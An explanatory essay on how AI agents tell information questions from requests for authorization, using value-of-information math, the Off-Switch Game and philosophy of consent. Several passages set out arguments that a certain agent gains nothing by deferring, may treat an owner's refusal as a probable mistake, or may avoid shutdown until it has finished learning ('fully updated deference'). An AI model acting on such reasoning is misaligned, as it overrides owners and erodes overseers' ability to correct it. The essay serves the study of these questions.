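# When an AI agent asks for information and when it asks for authorization

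## Two reasons for an agent to stop and ask

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, sending messages or changing files. This is roughly the definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People give agents tasks in a sentence or two, which rarely settles every choice that comes up. When a choice is left open, the agent must either use its own judgment or stop and ask a person.

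Suppose a user types "free up space on my laptop". The agent searches the disk and finds two large folders, one of current work and one of old backups. Permanently deleting the backups would free plenty of space. If the agent cannot tell which folder is which, it might ask, "Which of these two folders is the backup?" Even if it can tell, it might still stop and ask, "May I delete it?"

The agent lacks something different in each case, though a designer could easily group both questions under "checking with the user". One of the folders was already the backup before anybody asked, and the agent could perhaps have found out which by opening a few files and reading the dates. But if the owner has never given the go-ahead, the agent can't find it by opening files.

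The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*, here the owner of the laptop. An agent asks an *information question* to reduce its uncertainty about facts or about what the principal wants. It makes an *authorization request* to obtain a permission it does not yet have. Perhaps only the owner can answer "Do you still care about these old photos?", but the answer is still information. The owner might be glad to see the backups go without ever having told anyone to delete them. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, lists four things an agent may seek by asking: a goal, evidence, a preference or authorization. The first three are information under the definitions above.

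Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, already makes this distinction. According to its documentation, Claude turns to the user when it needs permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, or when it has a clarifying question, for example about which database to use. Both requests go to the same function in the developer's program, and the agent pauses until that function returns an answer. For a permission prompt, the program returns "allow" or "deny" and can attach a rule that lets matching actions skip the prompt in future. For a clarifying question, it returns the options the user picked.

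Anthropic's autonomy study gives some idea of how often each need arises. The company had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. That figure probably understates the role of permission, because by default the software makes the user approve each action whether or not the model would have asked. Another 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access. These are hard to classify, because asking for a password resembles asking for information, but giving someone a password is also a common way to authorize access.

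### A third motive

People also consult one another when they already have the facts and permission they need. *Taking Advice* (1997) describes an experiment in which participants received low, medium or high levels of training on a task where some judgments mattered more than others. In a later test session, they received advice instead of feedback. The more an advisor's experience exceeded their own, the more advice they took, as one would expect of people trying to improve their accuracy. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. The experimenters concluded that people were sharing responsibility when an error would be serious.

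That reading is plausible but not the only one, since a careful judge might want an extra check on an important decision purely to get it right. Still, wanting to share responsibility is a familiar motive in offices. A *responsibility-sharing request* is a question someone asks so that another person takes on part of the responsibility for the outcome. An agent makes one if it knows which folder is the backup and already has permission to delete it, but asks the owner "You're sure about this?" so that the owner will share responsibility if the deletion goes wrong.

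An agent that wants to share responsibility for a decision can ask either "Is this the right folder?" or "May I delete it?", so the wording doesn't reveal the motive. The motives differ in what would make the question unnecessary. If the agent finds a label on the folder that reads "backup, 2021", it no longer needs to ask which folder is which, but it still needs authorization to delete it. If it then finds a written instruction from the owner to delete all backups older than three years, it no longer needs to ask for authorization either. An agent that keeps asking when it has no doubt about the label or the instruction has another motive, such as sharing responsibility.

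### "Am I allowed to?" and "May I?"

A question about permission can be a request for information or for authorization. Walter (2015), writing on the Cambridge Dictionary's blog for learners of English, gives "May I borrow your pen?" as a formal way to ask for permission, and recommends "Are we allowed…" to a speaker who is unsure whether something is permitted. Anyone who knows the rules can answer "Am I allowed to?", because the speaker wants to know whether permission already exists, but "May I?" is a request for new permission, which only someone with the authority to grant it can give.

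English can use the same words for both replies. The British Council's grammar pages show "may" both giving permission ("You may go home now"), which linguists call the performative use, and saying that somebody has it ("Students may travel for free"), the descriptive use. Kaufmann (2026) explains in *Priority modality* that "You may take an apple" can be a permission when an authority says it and an assertion when a bystander does. Kaufmann recounts a model by the philosopher David Lewis that makes the difference exact. Lewis imagined a master, a slave, an onlooker and a "permissibility sphere", which is the set of possible courses of events in which the slave meets every obligation. When the onlooker says that the slave may do something, the sentence is true only if the sphere already allows it, but when the master says the same words, the sphere changes to make them true.

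A colleague who tells an agent "You may delete old backups" is reporting the owner's rules and can be wrong about them, whereas an owner who says it is giving permission. Starr (2016), in *Expressing permission*, builds this contrast into the meaning of "may". An ordinary statement rules out some of the ways the world might be, but on Starr's account a permission changes a ranking of what is to be done, without describing that ranking. Linguists disagree about whether "may" has two meanings or a single meaning with different effects depending on who says it. The dispute hardly matters for an agent waiting to delete a folder, since both sides accept that the effects differ.

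Even "Am I allowed to?" can have two true answers. Kaufmann distinguishes *weak permission*, where an action is merely compatible with the rules, from *strong permission*, where someone has explicitly allowed it. An agent that requests authorization is asking for strong permission. In Starr's example, a speaker says that you may eat apples and may not eat bananas, but does not mention cherries. Eating the cherries is then weakly permitted but not strongly permitted. The same is true of deleting the old backups. The owner asked for more space and didn't mention backups, so no rule forbids the agent from deleting them, but nobody has told it to.

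Android also separates asking for information from asking for authorization. In Android Developers' guide for people who write apps, *Request runtime permissions*, an app calls one function to check whether the user has already granted a permission, such as access to the camera. That call returns "granted" or "denied" and changes nothing. If the permission is missing, the app calls another function, which shows a dialog where the user can grant or refuse it. The guide also recommends that the app explain why it needs the permission, because the dialog states only which permission is being requested. Unlike someone asking for information, someone asking for authorization often has to inform the other person first, because a yes means little if that person doesn't understand the request.

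Tang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents. The agent keeps a *permission ledger* alongside its beliefs, a record of verified permissions that changes only when someone grants, alters or revokes one. The agent asks "Am I allowed to?" to find out what is in the ledger and "May I?" to request a new entry.

The ledger holds the owner's permission, which is different from technical access. The laptop's operating system may let the agent delete any file on the disk, but the owner may have switched on that access for some other purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care whether an agent's action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether the system allows it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

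### One sentence with several purposes

In practice, an agent's question usually combines a request for information with a request for authorization. In a 2026 post about building trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes an agent that is submitting receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent realises that it does not know the cap. It asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. The agent is missing a fact, but it is also asking for permission to look in the drive. If the user only answers "yes", the agent has permission but still has to find the cap itself.

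The wording of a question can also hide whether the agent wants information or permission. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, points out that a request for consent can be so indirect that it never mentions the act in question. "Are you finished with these old backups?" is worded as a request for information. An owner who replies "yes" may mean only that they are finished with the backups, while an agent that wanted permission may take the reply as permission to delete them. The paper distinguishes *express* consent, which a person gives in words, from *inferred* consent, which others conclude from the person's conduct. The owner's "yes" expressly answers the question about the files, but permission to delete them can at best be inferred from it.

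An agent that asks "Shall I delete the folder called Archive?" may have all three motives at once. It may want to confirm that Archive is the backup, to get permission to delete it, and to have the owner's yes on record in case something goes wrong. If the owner thinks the agent is asking which folder is which and answers "yes, that's the one", the agent has confirmed that Archive is the backup. Whether it also has permission is debatable, and a permanent deletion can't be undone if the owner didn't mean to allow it.

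### The example in numbers

Applying a standard decision model to the example requires figures, and those below are invented for illustration. They assume that the user, the owner of the files and the principal are the same person, which would often be false for a laptop that belongs to an employer.

An agent's *beliefs* are the probabilities it assigns to the ways things might be. The only belief that matters here is the probability *p* that the owner is content to lose the files. Deleting them is worth +10 if the owner is content and −90 if not. Leaving them alone is worth 0. Asking reduces the total by 1, whatever the answer, and the owner answers at once and truthfully.

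| What the agent does | Owner is content to lose the files | Owner is not content |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | +10 | −90 |
| Leaves the files alone | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and deletes only after a yes | +9 | −1 |

The *cost of asking* is the interruption and the owner's time and attention. It is small for one question but adds up over many. Anthropic observes in its post on trustworthy agents that an agent that stops to ask every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

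The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. For deleting without asking, that comes to

10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 90.

At *p* = 0.8 the result is −10, so leaving the files alone is better than deleting them without asking. At *p* = 0.95 the result is +5. The break-even point is as high as *p* = 0.9 because an unwanted deletion loses nine times as much as a wanted one gains.

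Now let *p* be 1, perhaps because the agent has read years of the owner's messages and has no doubt left. It is then a *certain agent*: no possible answer would change which action it thinks best. Deleting at once is worth 10, and asking first is worth 9, because the owner will say yes and asking subtracts 1. In decision theory, a question's *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after the answer rather than before it. Here that gain is zero, so under this model the agent should delete the files without asking.

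Many people would say that it should still ask. The files belong to somebody else, the deletion is permanent, and the owner never mentioned backups. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test that separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, offers a little evidence that this intuition is common. Three computer-science students labeled a set of cases, and the majority chose asking for permission in both cases about storage cleanup. But the sample is small, and nobody told the students to suppose that the agent was certain. So people who want the agent to ask may not believe that *p* is really 1. Or they may accept that it is, but object that the table has a column for an owner who would be content and none for an owner who has said yes.

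## Why a value-of-information model stops asking once the agent is certain

In the backup example, an agent that was certain of the owner's wishes scored one point lower when it asked first. That result follows from how decision theory values a question, not from the figures invented for the example. The same reasoning applies when an agent decides whether to let a person overrule it or switch it off.

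### How to price a question

To price a question, an agent first works out how well it can expect to do without asking. It calculates the expected utility of each action open to it and takes the highest figure. It then goes through the answers it might receive. For each one, it updates its beliefs as though it had heard that answer, and again takes the expected utility of the best action. Averaging these figures, with more weight on likelier answers, gives the expected result of choosing after the answer. The agent subtracts the result of choosing now, and then the cost of asking:

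net value of asking = Σ *P*(*y*) × max EU(*a* | *y*) − max EU(*a*) − *c*

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, each maximum is the expected utility of the best action *a*, and *c* is the utility lost by asking. Everything before *c* is the value of information. The agent should ask if the total is positive.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents built on language models and traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966). The rule had reached software design by 1999, when Horvitz wrote about mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and a program share control of a task. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), Horvitz wanted such programs to use decision theory to choose between acting and consulting the user.

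In the backup example, the owner's truthful answer settles the matter. With probability *p* it is yes, and the agent gains 10 by deleting the files. Otherwise it leaves them alone for 0. Choosing after the answer is therefore worth 10*p*. Choosing now is worth 100*p* − 90 or 0, whichever is higher, so the value of the answer before costs is

10*p* − max(0, 100*p* − 90).

| Probability *p* that the owner is content | Best result without asking | Expected result after the answer | Value of the answer | Value minus the cost of 1 |
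|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The answer is worth most at *p* = 0.9, where the agent has the least reason to prefer one action to the other, rather than at 0.5, where it is least sure what the owner wants. Above 0.9 the formula reduces to 90(1 − *p*), the loss from an unwanted deletion multiplied by its probability. Once *p* passes about 0.989, this is less than 1, the cost of asking, so the agent has no reason to ask. The answer is also worth less than 1 below *p* = 0.1, where the agent is nearly sure the owner wants the files and should leave them where they are without asking.

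Higher stakes raise the upper threshold but don't remove it. If an unwanted deletion lost 9,000 instead of 90, the agent would keep asking until *p* reached about 0.9999. At *p* = 1 it would still delete the files without asking, because any loss multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. Even if asking carried no penalty, the certain agent would only be indifferent between asking and not asking, and the slightest penalty would make it delete without asking.

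### Why the value is never negative

Before costs, the value of information can be zero but not negative, because an agent that has heard an answer can still do what it would have done without it. Take the agent at *p* = 0.95, which would delete the files if it couldn't ask. If it asked and then deleted them whatever the owner said, it would gain 10 in 95% of cases and lose 90 in the rest, for an average of 5, the same as deleting without asking. Asking raises the average only if the agent leaves the files alone when the owner says no. That avoids a loss of 90 in 5% of cases, which adds 4.5 to the average.

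*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, learning an answer before acting can't lower the agent's expected utility. For any single action, the expected utilities after each possible answer average out to its expected utility now. Choosing the best action for each answer therefore can't produce a lower average than choosing one action for all of them. Mathematically, the value of the best action is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, so the result follows from Jensen's inequality.

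The proof needs several assumptions. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets them out for the version of the proof that Good published in 1967. The agent has to maximize expected utility and be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that AI agents will always meet either condition. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free evidence because the evidence could mislead it.

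Learning must also leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise limit their proof to questions that "change only information". The backup table meets this condition because an owner who says yes was content to lose the files before being asked. If the agent's options include only what it is permitted to do, a yes that also grants permission may break the condition by adding an option.

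### Doubts that make no difference

An agent can have plenty of doubts and still gain nothing by asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The agent may not know which airlines the user likes, and the user's answer would tell it something new, but it wouldn't help the agent choose because both flights are on the same airline. Asking when the user has to arrive could help. So an agent can be certain and still have doubts, as long as those doubts don't affect what it does.

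This can happen even with the most important question, which is whether the owner objects to the deletion. Suppose that the laptop's owner misreads one prompt in ten and gives the opposite of the intended answer, and that the agent starts at *p* = 0.99. If the owner says no, the owner may be content and have misread the prompt (probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099), or may really object (probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009). The first is eleven times as likely, so the agent still puts the chance that the owner is content at about 0.92. That is above the break-even point, so the agent would delete the files whether the owner said yes or no, and the question is worth nothing to it even before counting the drawbacks of asking.

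Under the model, an owner's refusal is one more piece of evidence about what the owner wants, and enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. The agent could then treat the refusal as a probable mistake, which few owners would tolerate.

The formula also assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of what it hears, which real agents may not do. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent that misuses an answer can end up worse off even when there is no penalty for asking. They therefore measure the value of a question during training. They run the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, making it ask in some runs and letting it continue as it normally would in others, and compare the results. The value measured this way can be negative. Leaving aside any penalty for asking, it should still be zero for an agent that would do the same thing after every answer.

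### Estimating the value for language-model agents

Users don't supply probabilities and utilities with their requests, so a system that uses the formula has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues get most of the estimates from the language model itself. The model is given a list of things the user might have in mind and assigns each a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility and revises the probabilities for each reply. Questions have to be yes-or-no or multiple choice, which limits the number of possible replies. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

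Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals was the target, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predict which of three flights a user would choose, and shop from instructions with some details removed. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The agent's method matched or beat the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the competitors for each condition but did not tune their own method.

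The method did less well when the cost per question was high. On the animal and disease tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its lead over the best competitor grew from 0.34 at a cost of 0.01 per question to 1.36 at a cost of 0.05. At 0.10, it fell 0.90 behind. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, since it would recognize when a question's expected benefit was smaller than its cost. The model was probably overestimating how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

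Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar system called REVOIR. It keeps a few written guesses about what the user wants and uses a language model to score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer under each guess and estimates how good the agent's next action would be after that answer. In a simulated household where the agent had to cook while learning preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

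Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version that chose questions by *information gain*, meaning how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, whether or not it affects what the agent does. They compared it with REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR's best correctness score was only slightly higher (0.55, against less than 0.54), but it reached that score after an average of 5.6 questions, while the information-gain version asked as many as nine.

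REVOIR also takes into account that a user may correct the agent after it acts. With corrections allowed, the agent asked fewer questions, because a wrong first attempt did little harm. A permanent deletion can't be corrected, so the agent with the backups has to get its information before it deletes anything.

A third method, from *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), considers the agent's uncertainty about the tool call it is about to make. A call has parameters to fill in, such as which contact to phone. If the user says "call Alex from work" and only one of the two Alexes in the address book has a work number, the agent needn't ask which one to call. Suri and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected rise in the probability of the agent's best candidate call, then subtract a penalty if the agent has already asked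 about that parameter.

To test the method, they assembled 716 requests for document editing, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and file management, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous tasks, their agent achieved 7–39% higher coverage than the methods they compared it with, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions. They used the same measure of uncertainty to train small models. The accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on When2Call, a test of when to call a tool, rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

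This measure counts a call only as right or wrong, so it treats a mistaken deletion as no worse than a mistaken search. In the backup example, it would give a question the same value at *p* = 0.05 as at *p* = 0.95, but an agent that guesses wrong misses a gain of 10 in the first case and loses 90 in the second. The method also treats a call as certain once every parameter has a value, so an agent that has settled on the command to delete the folder called Archive would run it without asking anything.

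### What a question costs

These systems also need a numerical penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR penalizes messages that exceed a word limit. Both are reasonable simplifications for one agent with one user, but people increasingly run several agents at once, and a question from one can delay the others.

Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time the person spends answering, for each period a task remains unfinished, and for each search an agent makes. An agent that lacks a fact can search the records, work on other parts of the task, or ask. It can also ask and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.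 They find that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits.

Suppose a manager is available half the time, and two agents cannot continue until the manager answers them. One task loses 4 for each period of delay and the other loses 1. If the manager answers the urgent question first, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a loss of 2. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates this added loss for every pair of tasks. Across 864 simulated sets of tasks, the policy's total loss was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking.

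Language-model agents also chose suppliers under the same policies. They chose correctly every time, so the policies differed only in cost. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, taking shared attention into account reduced the cost by 11% on average. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them.

In this model an agent never acts on a guess, so Wang and colleagues don't compare asking with acting despite doubt. But their costs can be used in the backup formula. If other agents' waiting questions raised the cost of asking about the backups from 1 to 4.5, the agent would stop asking at *p* = 0.95 instead of 0.989. A busy owner would get fewer questions, and the agent would delete more files without asking.

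### The incentive to let a person decide

An agent that asks "May I delete it?" and obeys the answer lets the owner decide, as well as gathering information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to let a human decide. A robot is considering an action whose utility to a human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot may not. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human.

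A rational human allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting therefore produces *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(*U*, 0). The robot doesn't know *U*, so it values waiting at the average, E[max(*U*, 0)]. If it doesn't wait, the best it can do is either act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected utility. That is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

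Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. In the backup example, *U* is +10 with probability *p* and −90 otherwise, so Δ is 10*p* − max(0, 100*p* − 90), which equals the value of the owner's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also call their argument analogous to the theorem that the value of information is never negative.

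If the robot knows *U*, both terms become max(*U*, 0), so the incentive to defer is zero. Neth adapts an example by Stuart Russell to show that the incentive shrinks even before the robot is certain. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks any utility between −40 and 60 is equally likely, booking at once has an expected utility of 10 and deferring to Alice has 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, booking has 40 and deferring 40.5. If asking reduced utility by 1, it would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

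A robot that knows *U* has a reason to bypass the human only if the human is sometimes irrational or waiting has a downside, and in practice both are true. If the robot knows that the action is worth 10 and the human wrongly refuses one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot certain of *U*, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a related result for people with limited rationality, that the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

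Neth points out that when a person's signals are unreliable, an agent can have reason to learn from that person without having reason to defer to them. When the owner misreads one prompt in ten and *p* = 0.99, deleting at once is worth 9. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an agent that asks but decides for itself also expects 9, while one that asks and obeys expects only 8.82, because most of the owner's refusals would be mistakes. So an agent that cares only about outcomes may have a reason not to give the owner the final say even when it has some doubt.

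### When the agent knows more than the person

To know *U*, the robot needs to know relevant facts about the world as well as the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that understands someone's preferences perfectly may still lack a fact the person has, and so do something the person knows to be disastrous. In their game, only the robot lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each side have information that the other lacks.

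One of their examples also involves deleting files. A person wants an AI assistant's help, and the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system with equal probability. Only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant can see which it has written. The payoffs from running the code are:

| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
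|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person doesn't know which code is waiting. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Each version is equally likely, so always asking has an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old-version code at once, which risks a loss of only 1, and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

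Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no useful information beyond what the person has can always defer without lowering the payoff. When the person has no useful information that the assistant lacks, they show that there is a best plan in which the assistant never defers. Waiting doesn't lower the payoff in their game, so a fully informed assistant can also wait, but if asking lowered the payoff at all, waiting would be the worse choice. Between these two extremes, giving the person more information can even make the assistant defer less often.

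The assistant could get around the file problem by telling the person which code it had written. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the whole decision without any loss. The expected result would therefore be equally good whether the person or the assistant made the final decision. The payoffs give no extra weight to the person for owning the computer.

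### Fully updated deference

The Off-Switch Game suggests that developers can make powerful AI systems safer by keeping them uncertain about what people want, which gives the systems a reason to accept correction. Some alignment researchers object that this reason won't last, a problem they call *fully updated deference*.

Suppose a system thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one, and that people know which. When they reach for the off switch, it concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong function and lets them turn it off. But it could instead watch people until it has learned which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If the system is much more capable than people, it may expect this to go better than being off while people pursue the goal themselves. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has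 a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it can finish learning.

The obvious repairs don't work well. Developers might make the system believe that human behavior reveals nothing about the right function, but then it would have no reason to defer when a person reaches for the switch. They might instead give it doubts that no evidence could resolve. It would then weight each function by its probability and maximize the average, just as if it had a single fixed goal.

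Defenders of the approach reply that the failure comes from the system's false beliefs rather than from the approach itself. The objection usually assumes that none of the functions the system considers matches what people actually want, so the system has ruled out the truth from the start. If the true function is among them and the system still refuses to shut down after learning everything it can, the refusal is good for people as long as the system is right that shutting down would be worse for them. If it is wrong, its false beliefs might come from a badly chosen *prior* (the probabilities it started with) or from a training process that rewarded effective action over accurate belief. These problems are serious, but they would affect almost any approach to alignment.

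The critics reply that they wanted systems to accept correction because they expect the prior to be wrong. They doubt that anyone knows how to write a prior that leads to the right values, even with unlimited evidence, and they hoped that a willingness to accept shutdown would limit the damage. If uncertainty produces that willingness only until the system finishes learning, it offers no protection against a system that has learned the wrong values. The outlook is better if systems will take a long time to finish learning, or if the study of human values advances quickly enough to give each generation of systems a good enough prior.

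The critics have the stronger argument if the aim is a safeguard against the designers' own mistakes. Suppose the agent on the laptop considered only explanations in which people don't need folders they never open, and so reached *p* = 1. If the owner is keeping the old backups as evidence for a lawsuit, the agent has ruled out the truth. The possibility that it is wrong is a good reason to ask, separate from the need for authorization, but the agent still calculates that asking has zero value.

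## What a permission changes that a fact does not

An owner who replies "yes, delete it" may change what the agent is allowed to do, as well as what it believes. Philosophers use the term *normative power* for the ability to change what someone is permitted or obliged to do by communicating the intention to do so.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea in 1972 from the older notion of a legal power, such as the power to make a will. *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* (Murphy, 2025) explains that Raz needed a narrower test than whether an act changes someone's legal position. Moving house also does that, but people move for all sorts of reasons, whereas they normally sign a will only for its legal effects. The law gives the signature those effects so that people can choose them. Raz applied the same test to morality.

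According to Raz, using a power changes the situation "normatively" rather than "causally". Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests one way to explain this: making a promise takes only the ordinary ability to speak, but in the right setting the promise partly constitutes the obligation rather than causing it. Essert (2016), in *Legal Powers in Private Law*, similarly argues that people with legal powers can change their own or others' legal position by communicating an intention to do so, without having to change any other facts.

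Suppose the agent was already certain that the owner wouldn't mind losing the backups. When the owner says yes, that doesn't change the files, the owner's feelings about them, or the agent's estimate of those feelings. But the agent is now allowed to delete the folder, and it might not have been before.

### Three ways to answer "May I delete it?"

*Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), by the philosopher David Enoch, opens with an example in which Enoch is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read it until he asks you to. Enoch calls giving someone a reason in this way *robust* reason-giving, and distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds. *Epistemic* reason-giving points out a reason that someone already has. *Triggering* changes the facts so that an existing reason applies. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, illustrates triggering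 with the rule that you shouldn't spend so much that you can't pay the rent. A new fact can make that rule apply, but the rule already existed.

The owner of the laptop could give the agent any of three answers. "Everything in that folder is also on the main disk" is epistemic, because the agent learns that the deletion was already harmless. "I've just copied it to an external drive" is triggering, because the owner has just made a risky deletion safe. "Yes, delete it" gives the agent permission. A colleague who knew the files could have given the first answer, and anyone with a spare drive could have made the second one true. The agent learns from either of these that deleting the folder would do no harm, but it still doesn't have permission to delete it.

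Permission also differs from a request or a command. "You may delete it" lifts a restriction, but the agent can still leave the folder alone if it finds another way to free up space. "Please delete it" gives the agent a reason to act, and "delete it", from someone entitled to give orders, creates a duty.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can create a reason or a permission just by speaking. Enoch treats robust reason-giving as a special case of triggering, in which the speaker intends the request itself to bring an existing reason into play. On this account, there was already a rule against deleting people's files without their agreement, and the owner's yes satisfies its condition. Critics object that threats also trigger existing reasons, yet seem quite different from requests. *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time* defends the stronger view that people can directly change what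 others ought to do, without relying on an institution or on a change in the other facts that give people reasons.

Murphy thinks that consent needs no special power, because a right over your own body already includes the right to decide who may touch it. The same reasoning would apply to the owner's files. On all three accounts, the owner's permission does something that a more accurate estimate of the owner's wishes can't do.

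### Does consent have to be communicated?

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has argued that consent is a state of mind, and that saying "yes" is only evidence of it. An attraction of this view is that someone who has privately decided to let a friend borrow the car doesn't seem wronged if the friend takes it before being told. Koch (2024), in *Normative powers without conventions*, argues instead that people exercise powers such as consent by communicating a suitable intention, and that they can do so even where no social practice gives the communication its effect.

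*Do We Have Normative Powers* (Chang, 2020) gives examples for and against the idea that exercising a normative power requires someone else to understand what is being done. If A promises to wash B's car, the promise succeeds only if B understands what A is doing, and consent seems to require the same understanding. But someone alone on their deathbed may still be able to exercise a normative power.

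Raz's own definition falls between the two views. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains that Raz thought people consent when they act, or fail to act, in the belief that this will change someone's rights or duties, and that it will do so because they hold that belief. That change needn't be their purpose. People who enter a park after reading that all visitors must follow its rules may consent to the rules, even if they only want to enjoy the park.

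If Alexander is right, the owner may already have consented in private, so an agent that asks "May I delete it?" may only need to find out whether they have. That makes the question closer to an information question than it looks. On Koch's view, there is no consent to find out about until the owner communicates a decision. Koch's view suits delegation better, because the owner can think about the deletion, lean towards it and change their mind without having permitted anything.

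Even on Alexander's view, an agent that knows the owner would be content doesn't yet know that the owner has consented. The owner may not have thought about the backups for years. The agent would be relying on *hypothetical consent*, the consent a person would have given if asked.

### Who can give permission

Someone has standing to permit an action if it falls within their rights or if a rule puts them in charge of it. Murphy quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's description of a sphere in which people have "a decisive say-so" over how others treat them. The laptop's owner can let the agent delete the owner's backups, but not a housemate's photos on the same disk. If the laptop belongs to an employer, the person using it may have no right to permit the deletion of work files, however well they know what the files contain.

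A person can have standing without being the best person to decide. In Murphy's example, a university's rules give the dean the power to suspend students who protest in the library. It might be better if a committee of professors had that power, but the dean has it. An agent can therefore have good reason to get its facts from one person and its permission from another. The system administrator may know exactly which backups are obsolete and still have to leave the decision to the head of the department.

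The person who gives permission can take it back. Murphy points out that a guest may stay in your house only until you tell them to leave, plus a reasonable time to get out, because consent gives the guest no claim against you. A promise is different, since only the person who received it can release you from it. So if the owner says "stop" halfway through a deletion, the owner's earlier agreement doesn't entitle the agent to finish.

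### When the agent knows better

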